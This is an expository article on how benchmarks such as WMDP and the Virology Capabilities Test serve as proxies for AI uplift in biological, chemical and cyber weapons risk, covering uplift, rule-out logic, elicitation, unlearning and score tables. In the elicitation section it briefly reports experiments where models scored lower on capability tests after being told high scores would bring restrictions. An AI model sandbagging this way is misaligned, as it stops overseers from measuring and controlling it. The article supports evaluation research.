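# Automatically graded question sets as proxies for AI uplift in hazardous domains

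## What automatically graded question sets are meant to show

An automatically graded question set is a fixed list of questions with answers or marking criteria written in advance, so that software can score any AI model on it. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these sets before they release a new model. Government institutes and independent research groups run them too. Some sets test whether a model can answer questions on virology, chemical agents, nuclear material or computer intrusion as well as a specialist can. The worry is that someone who wants to build a weapon but lacks the training could get the expertise from a model.

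Testers call any fixed set of questions or tasks with automatic scoring a benchmark, and benchmarks make up much of the published evidence on AI's biological risks. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies, four of which had published nothing on the subject. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg say benchmarks appeal partly because only their scores allow easy numerical comparison between companies and over time.

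The questions come in four formats. A single-answer question is multiple choice with one correct option. A multiple-response question lists several statements, and the model earns the mark only if it judges all of them correctly. A short-answer question calls for a word, a number, or one or two sentences, which software compares with a stored answer. For a rubric-graded question, the model writes a long answer. A second language model, called the autograder, marks that answer against a rubric, which lists points the answer must or must not contain.

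How much a score shows depends partly on the question format. Blind guessing earns 20% on single-answer questions with five options, but only about 3% on multiple-response questions with five true-or-false statements each. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that patterns in the answer options can help a model pick the right one, and that multiple-choice scores may correlate poorly with scores on open questions. On open questions, though, good writing can hide limited knowledge.

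### Uplift and test scores

Testers want to know an AI model's uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with only the internet and other ordinary resources. Suppose people in some group, such as science graduates with no laboratory experience, complete a task with probability p₀ using ordinary resources alone, and with probability p₁ when they also have the model. Uplift is then the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ / p₀.

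Uplift can look very different as a ratio than as a difference in percentage points. Rises from 1% to 11% and from 50% to 60% are both ten points, but the first is elevenfold and the second is only a factor of 1.2. A high baseline also limits how large a ratio can be, since a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic, when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, set a threshold at five times an internet-only baseline of 25%. That would be 125%, and the published description did not give the range of the scale. Many studies have no success rate, because participants write plans or answers and experts mark them. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, from January 2024, therefore reported uplift in points on a ten-point accuracy scale. Access to the model added 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and neither gain was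 statistically significant.

People also use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting definitions. The policy institute RAND counts any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) meant the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the term for the improvement of one model version over another, with no person involved. For dangerous tasks, the baseline needs to be chosen as carefully as the task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) compares what a determined user can do with a model to what that user could already do with open documents, search engines and common software, so that the model isn't blamed for repeating what a search would have found.

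The result of a question set is the share of questions that the model answers correctly by itself, with no user and no comparison group, so it provides neither p₀ nor p₁. A model that scores 90% could give a novice no uplift if the novice could have looked up the same answers or could not use them, while a model that scores 40% could help a great deal if its correct answers cover the steps where people get stuck. The score is an easily measured proxy for uplift, which is hard or dangerous to measure directly. Testers accept the proxy partly because measuring uplift directly may be illegal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that a study of AI assistance in weapons development could violate national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

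### From a score to a risk

Judging how dangerous a model is from its score requires three inferences: from the score to what the model can do, from the model's ability to what a person could do with its help, and from that person's performance to the chance of real harm. Each inference depends on assumptions that the score cannot confirm.

A score supports a claim about ability only if the test has construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two threats to validity in trials that also apply to question sets. A test may cover only a small part of the ability, or scores may rise for unrelated reasons, such as fluent or wordy answers. Ho and Berg give the example of ProtocolQA, a set whose makers planted errors in published laboratory protocols and had models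 look for them. A person with bad intentions could use the correct published version, so it is hard to say what a high score means for misuse. A model may also have memorised the answers if the test leaked into its training data. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a 2026 essay from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds such tests, concedes that the link between scores and potential for harm remains poorly understood.

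Inferring a person's performance from a model's ability assumes that the person can draw the ability out and use it. The model may refuse to answer, which is why *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, treats knowledge scores alone as an overstatement of risk. A layperson may also not know what to ask, or may lack the tacit knowledge (know-how that is usually gained by practice and hard to put into words) to act on a correct reply. In a 2026 study of non-experts working on biology benchmarks, Scale AI reported that the best model working alone often outscored the people who were using models, so something useful was lost between the model's output and the person's final answer.

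The model's own errors can also limit how much it helps, including errors the test did not check for. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given participants incorrect advice, so participants' poor manual skills were not the only cause of the shortfall. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends trials with people mainly for such cases, where other proxy tasks leave it unclear how much a model would help different attackers.

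A measured gain in a person's performance is still not a risk estimate. It turns into one only on the assumption that expertise was what held attackers back, and that people exist who have the intent, the money and the materials to use it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to put numbers on this step for one scenario, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. The model has six parameters:

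- the number of people of a given type, such as biologists with laboratory PhDs or holders of science and engineering degrees
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the deaths that would follow

Righetti then supposes trials have found that AI lets an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that it helps with attack plans which an expert panel finds satisfactory. Without further safeguards, the estimated chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range around the 1.0% runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work put the figure at 0.6%, also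 with wide ranges. The top of Righetti's range is nearly a hundred times the bottom, even though the calculation takes the trial results as given, which suggests that a test score alone is far from enough to estimate risk.

Specialists also disagree about which barriers matter. Sceptics whom Ho and Berg discuss stress hands-on skill and access to well-equipped laboratories. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the simplest path to misuse takes only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. No question set can settle that dispute, because question sets test what a model knows and the dispute is about people and equipment. A working group of test developers from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), starts from the premise that "none of these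 evaluations directly measure biological risk" (NTI, 2026).

### Why low scores carry more weight than high ones

Despite these gaps, a score can still reasonably change someone's mind about whether a model has a dangerous capability. Question sets are much better suited to ruling out such a capability (concluding from a test that the model lacks it) than to ruling one in (concluding that the model has it).

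Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model has a 30% chance of having some dangerous capability before any test. A model with the capability gets a high score 95% of the time. A model without it still gets a high score 60% of the time, because answering questions is easier than the real task. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability, and 285 of those would score high and 15 low. Of the 700 without it, 420 would score high and 280 low. Of the 705 high scorers, 285 would have the capability, so a high score raises the estimate from 30% to about 40%, which is hardly enough to act on. Of the 295 low scorers, only 15 would have it, so a low score cuts the estimate to about 5%, a sixth of what it was.

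The high score is weak evidence because 60% of the models without the capability could also get one. If only 10% could, the same result would raise the estimate from 30% to about 80%. The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, first posted in August 2024, was an early version of this argument for harder tests. It described a "weird one-directionality" in which a failing model is probably safe but a passing one is still not clearly dangerous. It warned that models could soon match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly precautions. Ho and Berg described roughly this situation a year later, with most of the public biology sets close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for a test to tell them apart, and the implications for risk uncertain.

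McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard treats a low score as stronger evidence than a high one. In their example answer, a fictional developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, will count as strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A score of 60% or more will count only as some evidence for that skill, and the developer will then test further. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say whether they set such cut-offs before or after the test, since a cut-off set afterwards can be chosen to fit the result.

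Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, appear to hold the reverse view, that a success proves a model can do at least that much, while a failure proves little because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the model's best performance. The two positions are compatible. A high score proves that the model can answer questions like those in the set, but not that it could guide a novice through the work. A low score makes it unlikely that the model could provide that guidance, but only if the score reflects the model's best performance.

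Rule-out therefore depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to get a model's best performance. In a well-known cybersecurity example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Barnett and Thiergart recount that another team then gave the same model better software tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Models may also score below their ability for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would bring restrictions. In the invented example, suppose that poor elicitation leaves a capable model with a 70% chance of a high score instead of 95%, and that nothing else changes. A low score then lowers the estimate only from 30% to 24%,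 so it provides much less reassurance.

Better elicitation can restore some of it. For misuse, testers need to find only what attackers could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outdo amateurs at elicitation but might not match a well-funded state. They also think that testers lose their advantage if the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, become public.

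A false rule-in leads to restrictions on a harmless model, and a false rule-out leads to the release of a dangerous one. SecureBio considers the second error far worse in biology, where the harm could be catastrophic. In the example, a model with a low score still has a 5% chance of having the capability, which is odds of about 19 to 1 against. If releasing a dangerous model would do more than 19 times the damage of restricting a harmless one, that 5% is too high for release without safeguards.

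Easy tests are lopsided in this way, but other methods can be lopsided in the opposite direction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defines an "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, with a separate ceiling for each direction. In the example above, a high score multiplies the odds of elevated risk by about 1.6, and a low score divides them by 8. Rescoring or reformatting the raw results cannot raise either ceiling. The paper calculates the opposite pattern for tests that look for a rare harmful output. A clean record barely changes the odds, but a single harmful output can nearly double them if the rate testers fear is twice the rate they would accept.

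### Question sets among other kinds of evidence

Question sets measure uplift indirectly, and the obvious alternative is to measure it directly. SecureBio ranks the available evidence in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical argument, evaluations, real-world uplift studies and actual incidents.

Argument means reasoning from the failures of past bioweapons programmes, from expert interviews or from what AI has done in other fields. It takes few resources and persuaded many of the people who now work on the problem, but it seldom convinces sceptics. Evaluations are the next tier up. They range from multiple-choice exams on college biology to long computer tasks in simulated research environments, and they are more useful the more closely they resemble a real threat. SecureBio compares them with test-tube studies in drug development, which come between a theory of how a drug works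 and a full clinical trial.

The main argument for evaluations over trials is that they take less money and time. By SecureBio's figures, a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that to run on each new model. A wet-lab uplift study, in which people handle real biological material, costs millions if it has enough participants to detect an effect. Researchers might repeat such a study every year, but not for every model release. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes an ideal trial that would give each non-expert $50,000 and about three months to make a relatively harmless virus from scratch. Half would have AI mentors and half would have only the internet. A hundred participants would need $5 million before any other expenses.

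An expensive trial can still give an unclear answer. It may recruit the wrong kind of participant, end too soon, or compare AI users with a control group whose members also used AI without saying so. Readers may then take "no effect" to mean "no risk", even though the trial could not have detected the risk. Trials also mostly rely on proxies, because researchers substitute harmless procedures for dangerous ones. SecureBio still ranks trials well above evaluations, and hopes to find scores that predict trial results, so that researchers could use a few expensive studies to calibrate many cheap tests. SecureBio builds tests and so has a stake in this argument, but the cost gap it describes is hard to dispute.

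Only an actual attack or a near miss would be stronger evidence, and even that might not be conclusive. SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who could almost have managed without AI, so investigators would have to show that they needed the model's help.

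## Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

The best-known multiple-choice set on weapons-related knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which a consortium of academics and technical consultants released in March 2024. It has 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity), each with four options and one correct answer. Despite the benchmark's name, none of the questions cover nuclear weapons. Writing them cost more than $200,000. When Ho and Berg surveyed AI companies' biological tests in 2025, WMDP was one of the three public sets that came up most often.

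### Questions close to dangerous knowledge

A public test of weapons knowledge could double as a study guide, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* to fall between ordinary textbook science, such as what mitochondria do, and information that would directly help an attacker. Some questions cover precursors, meaning research that a person would have to understand before attempting something dangerous. Others cover topics closely related to a sensitive one, or single components that an attacker would still have to combine. The researchers hope that a model's knowledge of this intermediate material tracks its knowledge of the more dangerous material.

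Li and colleagues chose topics by writing threat models, step-by-step accounts of how an attack might proceed. The one for biology runs from the initial idea, through repeated rounds of designing, building and testing, to release. They deliberately covered some steps lightly. For release, they included only questions about historical weapons programmes because they judged the rest too sensitive. In cybersecurity, more than 60% of the questions concern finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them, often the hardest part of an attack. Only 20 questions concern gathering information about a target. Nearly a third of the chemistry questions test general knowledge of the relevant materials.

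At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Li and colleagues immediately dropped any question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then screened each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and outside lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

The screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to check their proxy. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after they removed much of its biology knowledge. This is decent evidence that the public questions measure the same thing as the more sensitive ones. It is weaker evidence that either set measures how much a model could help someone build a weapon. Both sets came from the same writing process and share a format, so a trick that helps a model guess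 in one would probably help in the other. With only 122 questions, chance can also move a score by eight or nine percentage points in either direction.

### Removing knowledge from models

Li and colleagues also intended WMDP to test unlearning, the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model. Companies mostly try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. A model that lacks the knowledge can't provide it even then. A successful unlearning method should lower a model's WMDP score towards 25%, the result of random guessing, without lowering its scores on general tests.

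Their own method, called RMU, retrains part of the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Both terms measure the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. L_forget is the average squared distance between the activations on hazardous text and a large, fixed random vector. Shrinking this distance scrambles the model's processing of that text. L_retain is the average squared distance between the new activations on ordinary text and those of the original model. α sets how much weight is given to preserving ordinary ability.

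RMU cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the losses were concentrated in neighbouring subjects. Its score on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing.

The low scores were also fragile. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to a related model and then trained it further on cybersecurity text, its score recovered. They concede that their method may hide knowledge more than erase it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead filtered biology related to weapons out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models still knew little of that biology after 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens (word pieces)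 of the kind of text that had been removed. A low WMDP score is therefore more reassuring when the material was kept out of a model's training than when it was unlearned afterwards.

### Two ways to score an answer

Software can score a four-option question from the probabilities the model assigns to the options or from its written reply, and the two methods can give the same model different scores.

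Li and colleagues used probabilities. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The software shows it a line naming the subject, then the question, the four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". It then compares the probabilities of the four labels and records the largest. For a question x, the recorded answer is

ŷ = argmax log p(ℓ | x), where ℓ is A, B, C or D

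Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this formula for the WMDP chemistry questions, one of the company's tests of Beam. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 30%, C 25%, A 10% and D 5%, with the remaining 30% spread over other words. The software records B as the answer, although the model would write something else 70% of the time.

Label scoring gets an answer to every question because the model cannot refuse or ramble. However, it may understate what many recent models can do, because they reason at length before they answer and label scoring doesn't let them. It also requires access to the label probabilities, so outsiders may be unable to use it on closed models.

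With the other method, the model writes a reply and the software looks for the chosen letter. This is closer to how people use a model, and it leaves room for reasoning. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests with up to 65,536 tokens of output per answer. But a model can lose marks for reasons other than lack of knowledge. Meta found that two of its models, including Llama 4 Maverick, sometimes put their choice in the wrong format, so it used another language model to extract the letters. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b refused 3–4% of the questions in two of Meta's private biology sets. In three other biology tests, run by Reflection AI, the instructions showed the answer format with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software treated their answers as missing until the company corrected for it.

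Written replies can therefore score higher than label probabilities because the model can reason before answering, or lower because of refusals and stray symbols. Underestimates are the main concern when the test is used to rule out a dangerous capability, since a determined user might still get an answer from a model that refused in the test.

Readers of a published score may not be able to tell how the developer obtained it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed. It found that the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria for its WMDP test, including those it met in part.

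### Guessing, and questions that give themselves away

Random guessing earns 25% on four-option questions, so a raw score overstates what a model knows. The usual correction supposes that the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is then s = k + 0.25(1 − k), which rearranges to

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

In Li and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 82.2% on biology, which is (0.822 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 76%, after correcting for guessing. It scored 55.3% on cybersecurity, or about 40% corrected. The correction lowers its cybersecurity score from about two-thirds of its biology score to a little over half. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on biology, or about 8% corrected.

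The formula assumes that a model without the knowledge picks among the four options at random, but such a model can do much better than chance on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. When they gave three models the options without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because the model's reported training data ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

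All three models got the same 405 questions right, about 32% of the biology set. If their successes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been around 180 questions, so some questions can evidently be answered from the options alone. Doing so can still require knowledge of biology, although the longest-option rule requires none. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, the options describe what a viral enzyme does and only one description is true, so a model that knows some virology could pick it without seeing the question.

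The filtered models help to separate knowledge from test-taking. Giveaways helped even the most heavily filtered model, which had seen very little of the relevant biology. It scored 49.1% on the 405 giveaway questions and 34.7% on the others. A model trained on unfiltered data scored 73.3% and 43.2%, so knowledge helped on both kinds of question.

O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the biology set. One simply drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. It is only as strict as the three models used to build it, and a cleverer model might find patterns in what remains. The other, with 1,076 questions, is a fill-in version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The software places each possible answer after the question in turn and calculates how likely the model finds its text, averaged over its length so that short answers have no advantage:

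score(a) = (1/L) · Σ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

In the fill-in version of the test, the model doesn't see the full list of answers. The software scores each answer and picks the one with the highest score. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "both A and C" as an option. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on this version.

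Another experiment in *Deep Ignorance* raises more doubt about the ordinary format. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote biology papers to contain false information and trained filtered models on them, expecting scores to fall, but scores often rose. They suspect that text resembling biology, even when false, helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Unfamiliarity with multiple choice did not explain the filtered models' low scores, since extra training on nearly 99,000 ordinary multiple-choice items raised scores on the 868 questions by only about two points.

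### Scores from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4 answered more than four-fifths of WMDP's biology questions correctly in the paper that introduced the set, which left little room for later models to improve. The chemistry and cybersecurity questions stayed difficult for longer, but by 2026 strong models were doing well on all three parts. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the July 2026 launch of Grok 4.5 by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives scores for Grok 4.5 and its successor, both tested without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter.

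| Model | Tested by | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | Li and colleagues, 2024 | 82.2% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, 2026 | – | – | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | Reflection AI, 2026 | – | 78.2% | – |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI, 2026 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI, 2026 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.1% |

GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, had the best chemistry score of the open models that Reflection AI compared, and the weakest scored 58.6%. Those scores come from label probabilities, whereas SpaceXAI ran the Grok models at a high reasoning setting, so some of the gap between GLM-5.3 and Grok may come from the scoring method. The biology and chemistry questions can now do little to separate good models. Grok 4.6, the newer of the two Grok models, scored lower than the older one on both subjects, but the differences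 are equivalent to about 11 biology questions and 8 chemistry questions, which could easily be chance.

Li and colleagues did not use a human baseline, and treated GPT-4's results as the upper bound. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* puts human experts at 60% on WMDP, against about 87% for o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024. The expert score is surprisingly low, only 14 points above the score from always picking the longest option in biology, and about five above Llama 3.3's score without the questions. Zephyr-7B, a small model by the standards of early 2024, scored 63.7% in biology. The comparison is loose, since the experts may have answered a different selection of questions, but a test on which such a model can beat experts is weak evidence of whether a model can give expert-level help.

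### Is it only a science quiz?

Ho and Berg's main complaint about WMDP is that its questions often resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work. They suggest that this is because the benchmark is used in unlearning research. Researchers testing whether a method has removed a body of knowledge need many separate facts to check, and it matters less whether lacking those facts would hinder an attacker. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory work, much more informative.

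Meta's cybersecurity results offer some evidence that models with higher scores on the WMDP questions are not necessarily better at hacking. Of the four models Meta tested, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest WMDP score but solved the fewest of 40 hacking exercises, 7. The model with the lowest WMDP score, gpt-oss-120b at 61.4%, solved the most, 11. However, a gap of four exercises is small, and four models are too few to establish a pattern.

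Li and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They base their case on low scores because a model that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed for a weapon. They also respond to the argument that attackers' main obstacles are materials and equipment. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken these obstacles, they write, and some knowledge helps attackers get around them. Knowing about more dangerous threats could also raise the expected harm even if the other obstacles remained.

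Li and colleagues also criticize the more realistic tests that companies keep private. These tests tend to follow a few routes to a weapon, so a model that fails them might still be useful on another route. A broad set of questions covers more topics. This is a fair argument for breadth, but they deliberately left out the most sensitive topics, where a gap in a model's knowledge would be most reassuring.

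Low scores are of little use for judging the strongest models, which no longer get them. They can still be informative for small models and for models whose developers have tried to keep the knowledge out, but they need further scrutiny. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and tested models both with and without a passage containing the answer. Their filtered models did well when given the passage, so a search tool could make up for some of what a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues note that the user could run the same search without the model, which would limit the uplift. However, a user who could find the right paper might still need the model's help to understand it.

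### Chemistry and nuclear questions

ChemBench, which Mirza, Alampara and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, measures general chemical skill, which the 408 WMDP chemistry questions were never meant to do. It has more than 2,700 questions from across the subject and includes a comparison with human chemists. On average, the best models outscored the best chemist in the study, but they also failed some basic tasks and were often overconfident about their answers. Because ChemBench covers ordinary chemistry, a high score suggests that a model has the background a chemist would have, but does not show whether it could help someone procure, synthesize and handle a chemical weapon.

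There is far less to report on nuclear weapons. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that the company, since renamed SpaceXAI, did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities. It considered the risk of its models enabling malicious use generally low because strong controls on the spread of such weapons already exist. That argument relies on barriers outside the model and leaves the model's own knowledge unmeasured. The Grok 4.6 card includes a radiological and nuclear result of 97.9%, but this is the model's accuracy on a refusal test that Scale AI ran. The test measures how well the model handles requests it should decline, not how much it knows. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes nuclear testing in partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, but the company does not publish the results.

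## Tests compared with practising experts

A model's score is hard to interpret without an expert baseline, the score that human specialists get on the same questions under stated conditions. Li and colleagues released WMDP without one, but SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety included one when they published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Virologists answered VCT questions from their own specialties, and several publicly available AI models did better than most of them.

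### Writing questions about failed experiments

When an experiment fails, researchers have to interpret an ambiguous result, often an image, and decide what to try next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, they learn much of the necessary knowledge from colleagues, and textbooks seldom contain it. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about such situations, 221 of them with an image. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. In the multiple-response version, test takers choose from four to ten statements and get no credit for a partly correct selection.

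Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. SecureBio required contributors to have at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged nearly six years. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identity. Non-experts also tried to answer the questions using web searches, and SecureBio dropped any the non-experts could answer. In total, SecureBio removed more than a third of the questions during review and testing.

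The search test makes VCT a closer measure of uplift than most question sets, but it probably also lowers the experts' scores because it removes questions that people can easily look up.

The questions cover dual-use virology methods and closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. Researchers use every technique in the test daily in ordinary work, so VCT does not measure how hazardous a model's knowledge is. As with WMDP, testers have to assume that skill with the included material correlates with skill with the omitted material.

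For the baseline, virologists told SecureBio which methods they knew best, and each received questions on those methods. Someone who works on one family of viruses may never have used the methods that another family requires, so randomly assigned questions would have understated the experts' skill in their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the number of virologists as 36. AI Frontiers reported that none of them got questions they had helped to write or review. They worked under a time limit and, according to the 2025 announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, had access to the internet.

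### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on that expert's own questions, and o3 did better than 94% of the experts, which would be 34 of the 36.

| Model | VCT score | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
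| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 61% | – |

A model's overall score does not determine its rank among the experts. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% but ranked lower, at the 75th percentile, because the ranking compares the model with each expert on that expert's questions, while the overall score covers all 322.

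Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. SecureBio published the test more than a year later, so developers had been releasing models at this level before anyone could measure it. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out before the models that reason at length, so models first beat the median expert without long reasoning.

In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June, also beat every expert. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports a score of about 54% for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running it as an agent.

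The newest result is in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, scored about 61%, roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The expert baseline in SecureBio's chart is now 21.6%, slightly below the original figure. For both Astra models, SecureBio's scores exclude questions the model refused to answer. When OpenAI ran the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct.

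SecureBio has also made an updated version, VCT-v2, with fewer shortcuts to the right answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on VCT-v2, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. Shortcuts are therefore unlikely to explain much of the models' lead, unless the updated test is also easier in some other way. By contrast, scores on WMDP fell when O'Brien and colleagues removed its shortcuts.

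### How all-or-nothing marking widens the gap

A score of 22% makes the experts sound nearly helpless in their own specialties, but much of that impression comes from the marking rule. Suppose that a question has five statements and that someone judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then

P(correct) = p⁵

With 74% accuracy per statement, this gives a score of about 22%, the experts' average. With 85% accuracy it gives about 44%, which is o3's score, so an advantage of 11 percentage points per statement doubles the score. Matching GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61% would require about 91% accuracy per statement.

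These are illustrations and not measurements, since VCT questions have anywhere from four to ten statements. The number of statements makes a large difference:

| Statements in the question | 74% accuracy per statement | 85% accuracy | 91% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 52% | 69% |
| 5 | 22% | 44% | 62% |
| 10 | 5% | 20% | 39% |

With ten statements per question, the same 11-point advantage gives the model four times the expert's score. A test maker could therefore make a model look twice or four times as good as an expert just by changing the number of statements per question.

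Errors on the same question are probably not independent either. If every failed five-statement question contained exactly one mistake, the experts would have judged 84% of the statements correctly and o3 89%, a gap of only about four points. If mistakes cluster, because someone who misreads the scenario gets most of the statements wrong, accuracy per statement is lower than in the first illustration and the gap can be wider.

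All-or-nothing marking suits troubleshooting to some extent, because one false belief about a failed experiment can lead a researcher to fix the wrong thing. But a virologist who judges four out of five statements correctly gets no marks, even though they may well know enough to rescue the experiment. The rule exaggerates how far ahead the models are. It is much less likely to have reversed the ranking of models and virologists, because whoever is more accurate on each statement will usually get more whole questions right.

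### Molecular biology, human pathogens and rare knowledge

SecureBio has built three related tests, all without images, and had experts take them for comparison. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) follows VCT's design but covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has the same design and covers laboratory work on pathogens whose misuse a panel considered especially worrying. World Class Biology (WCB) has 96 rubric-graded questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have.

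| Model | MBCT | HPCT | WCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 56.2% | 64.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 60% | 66.5% | about 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 65.9% | 61.6% |

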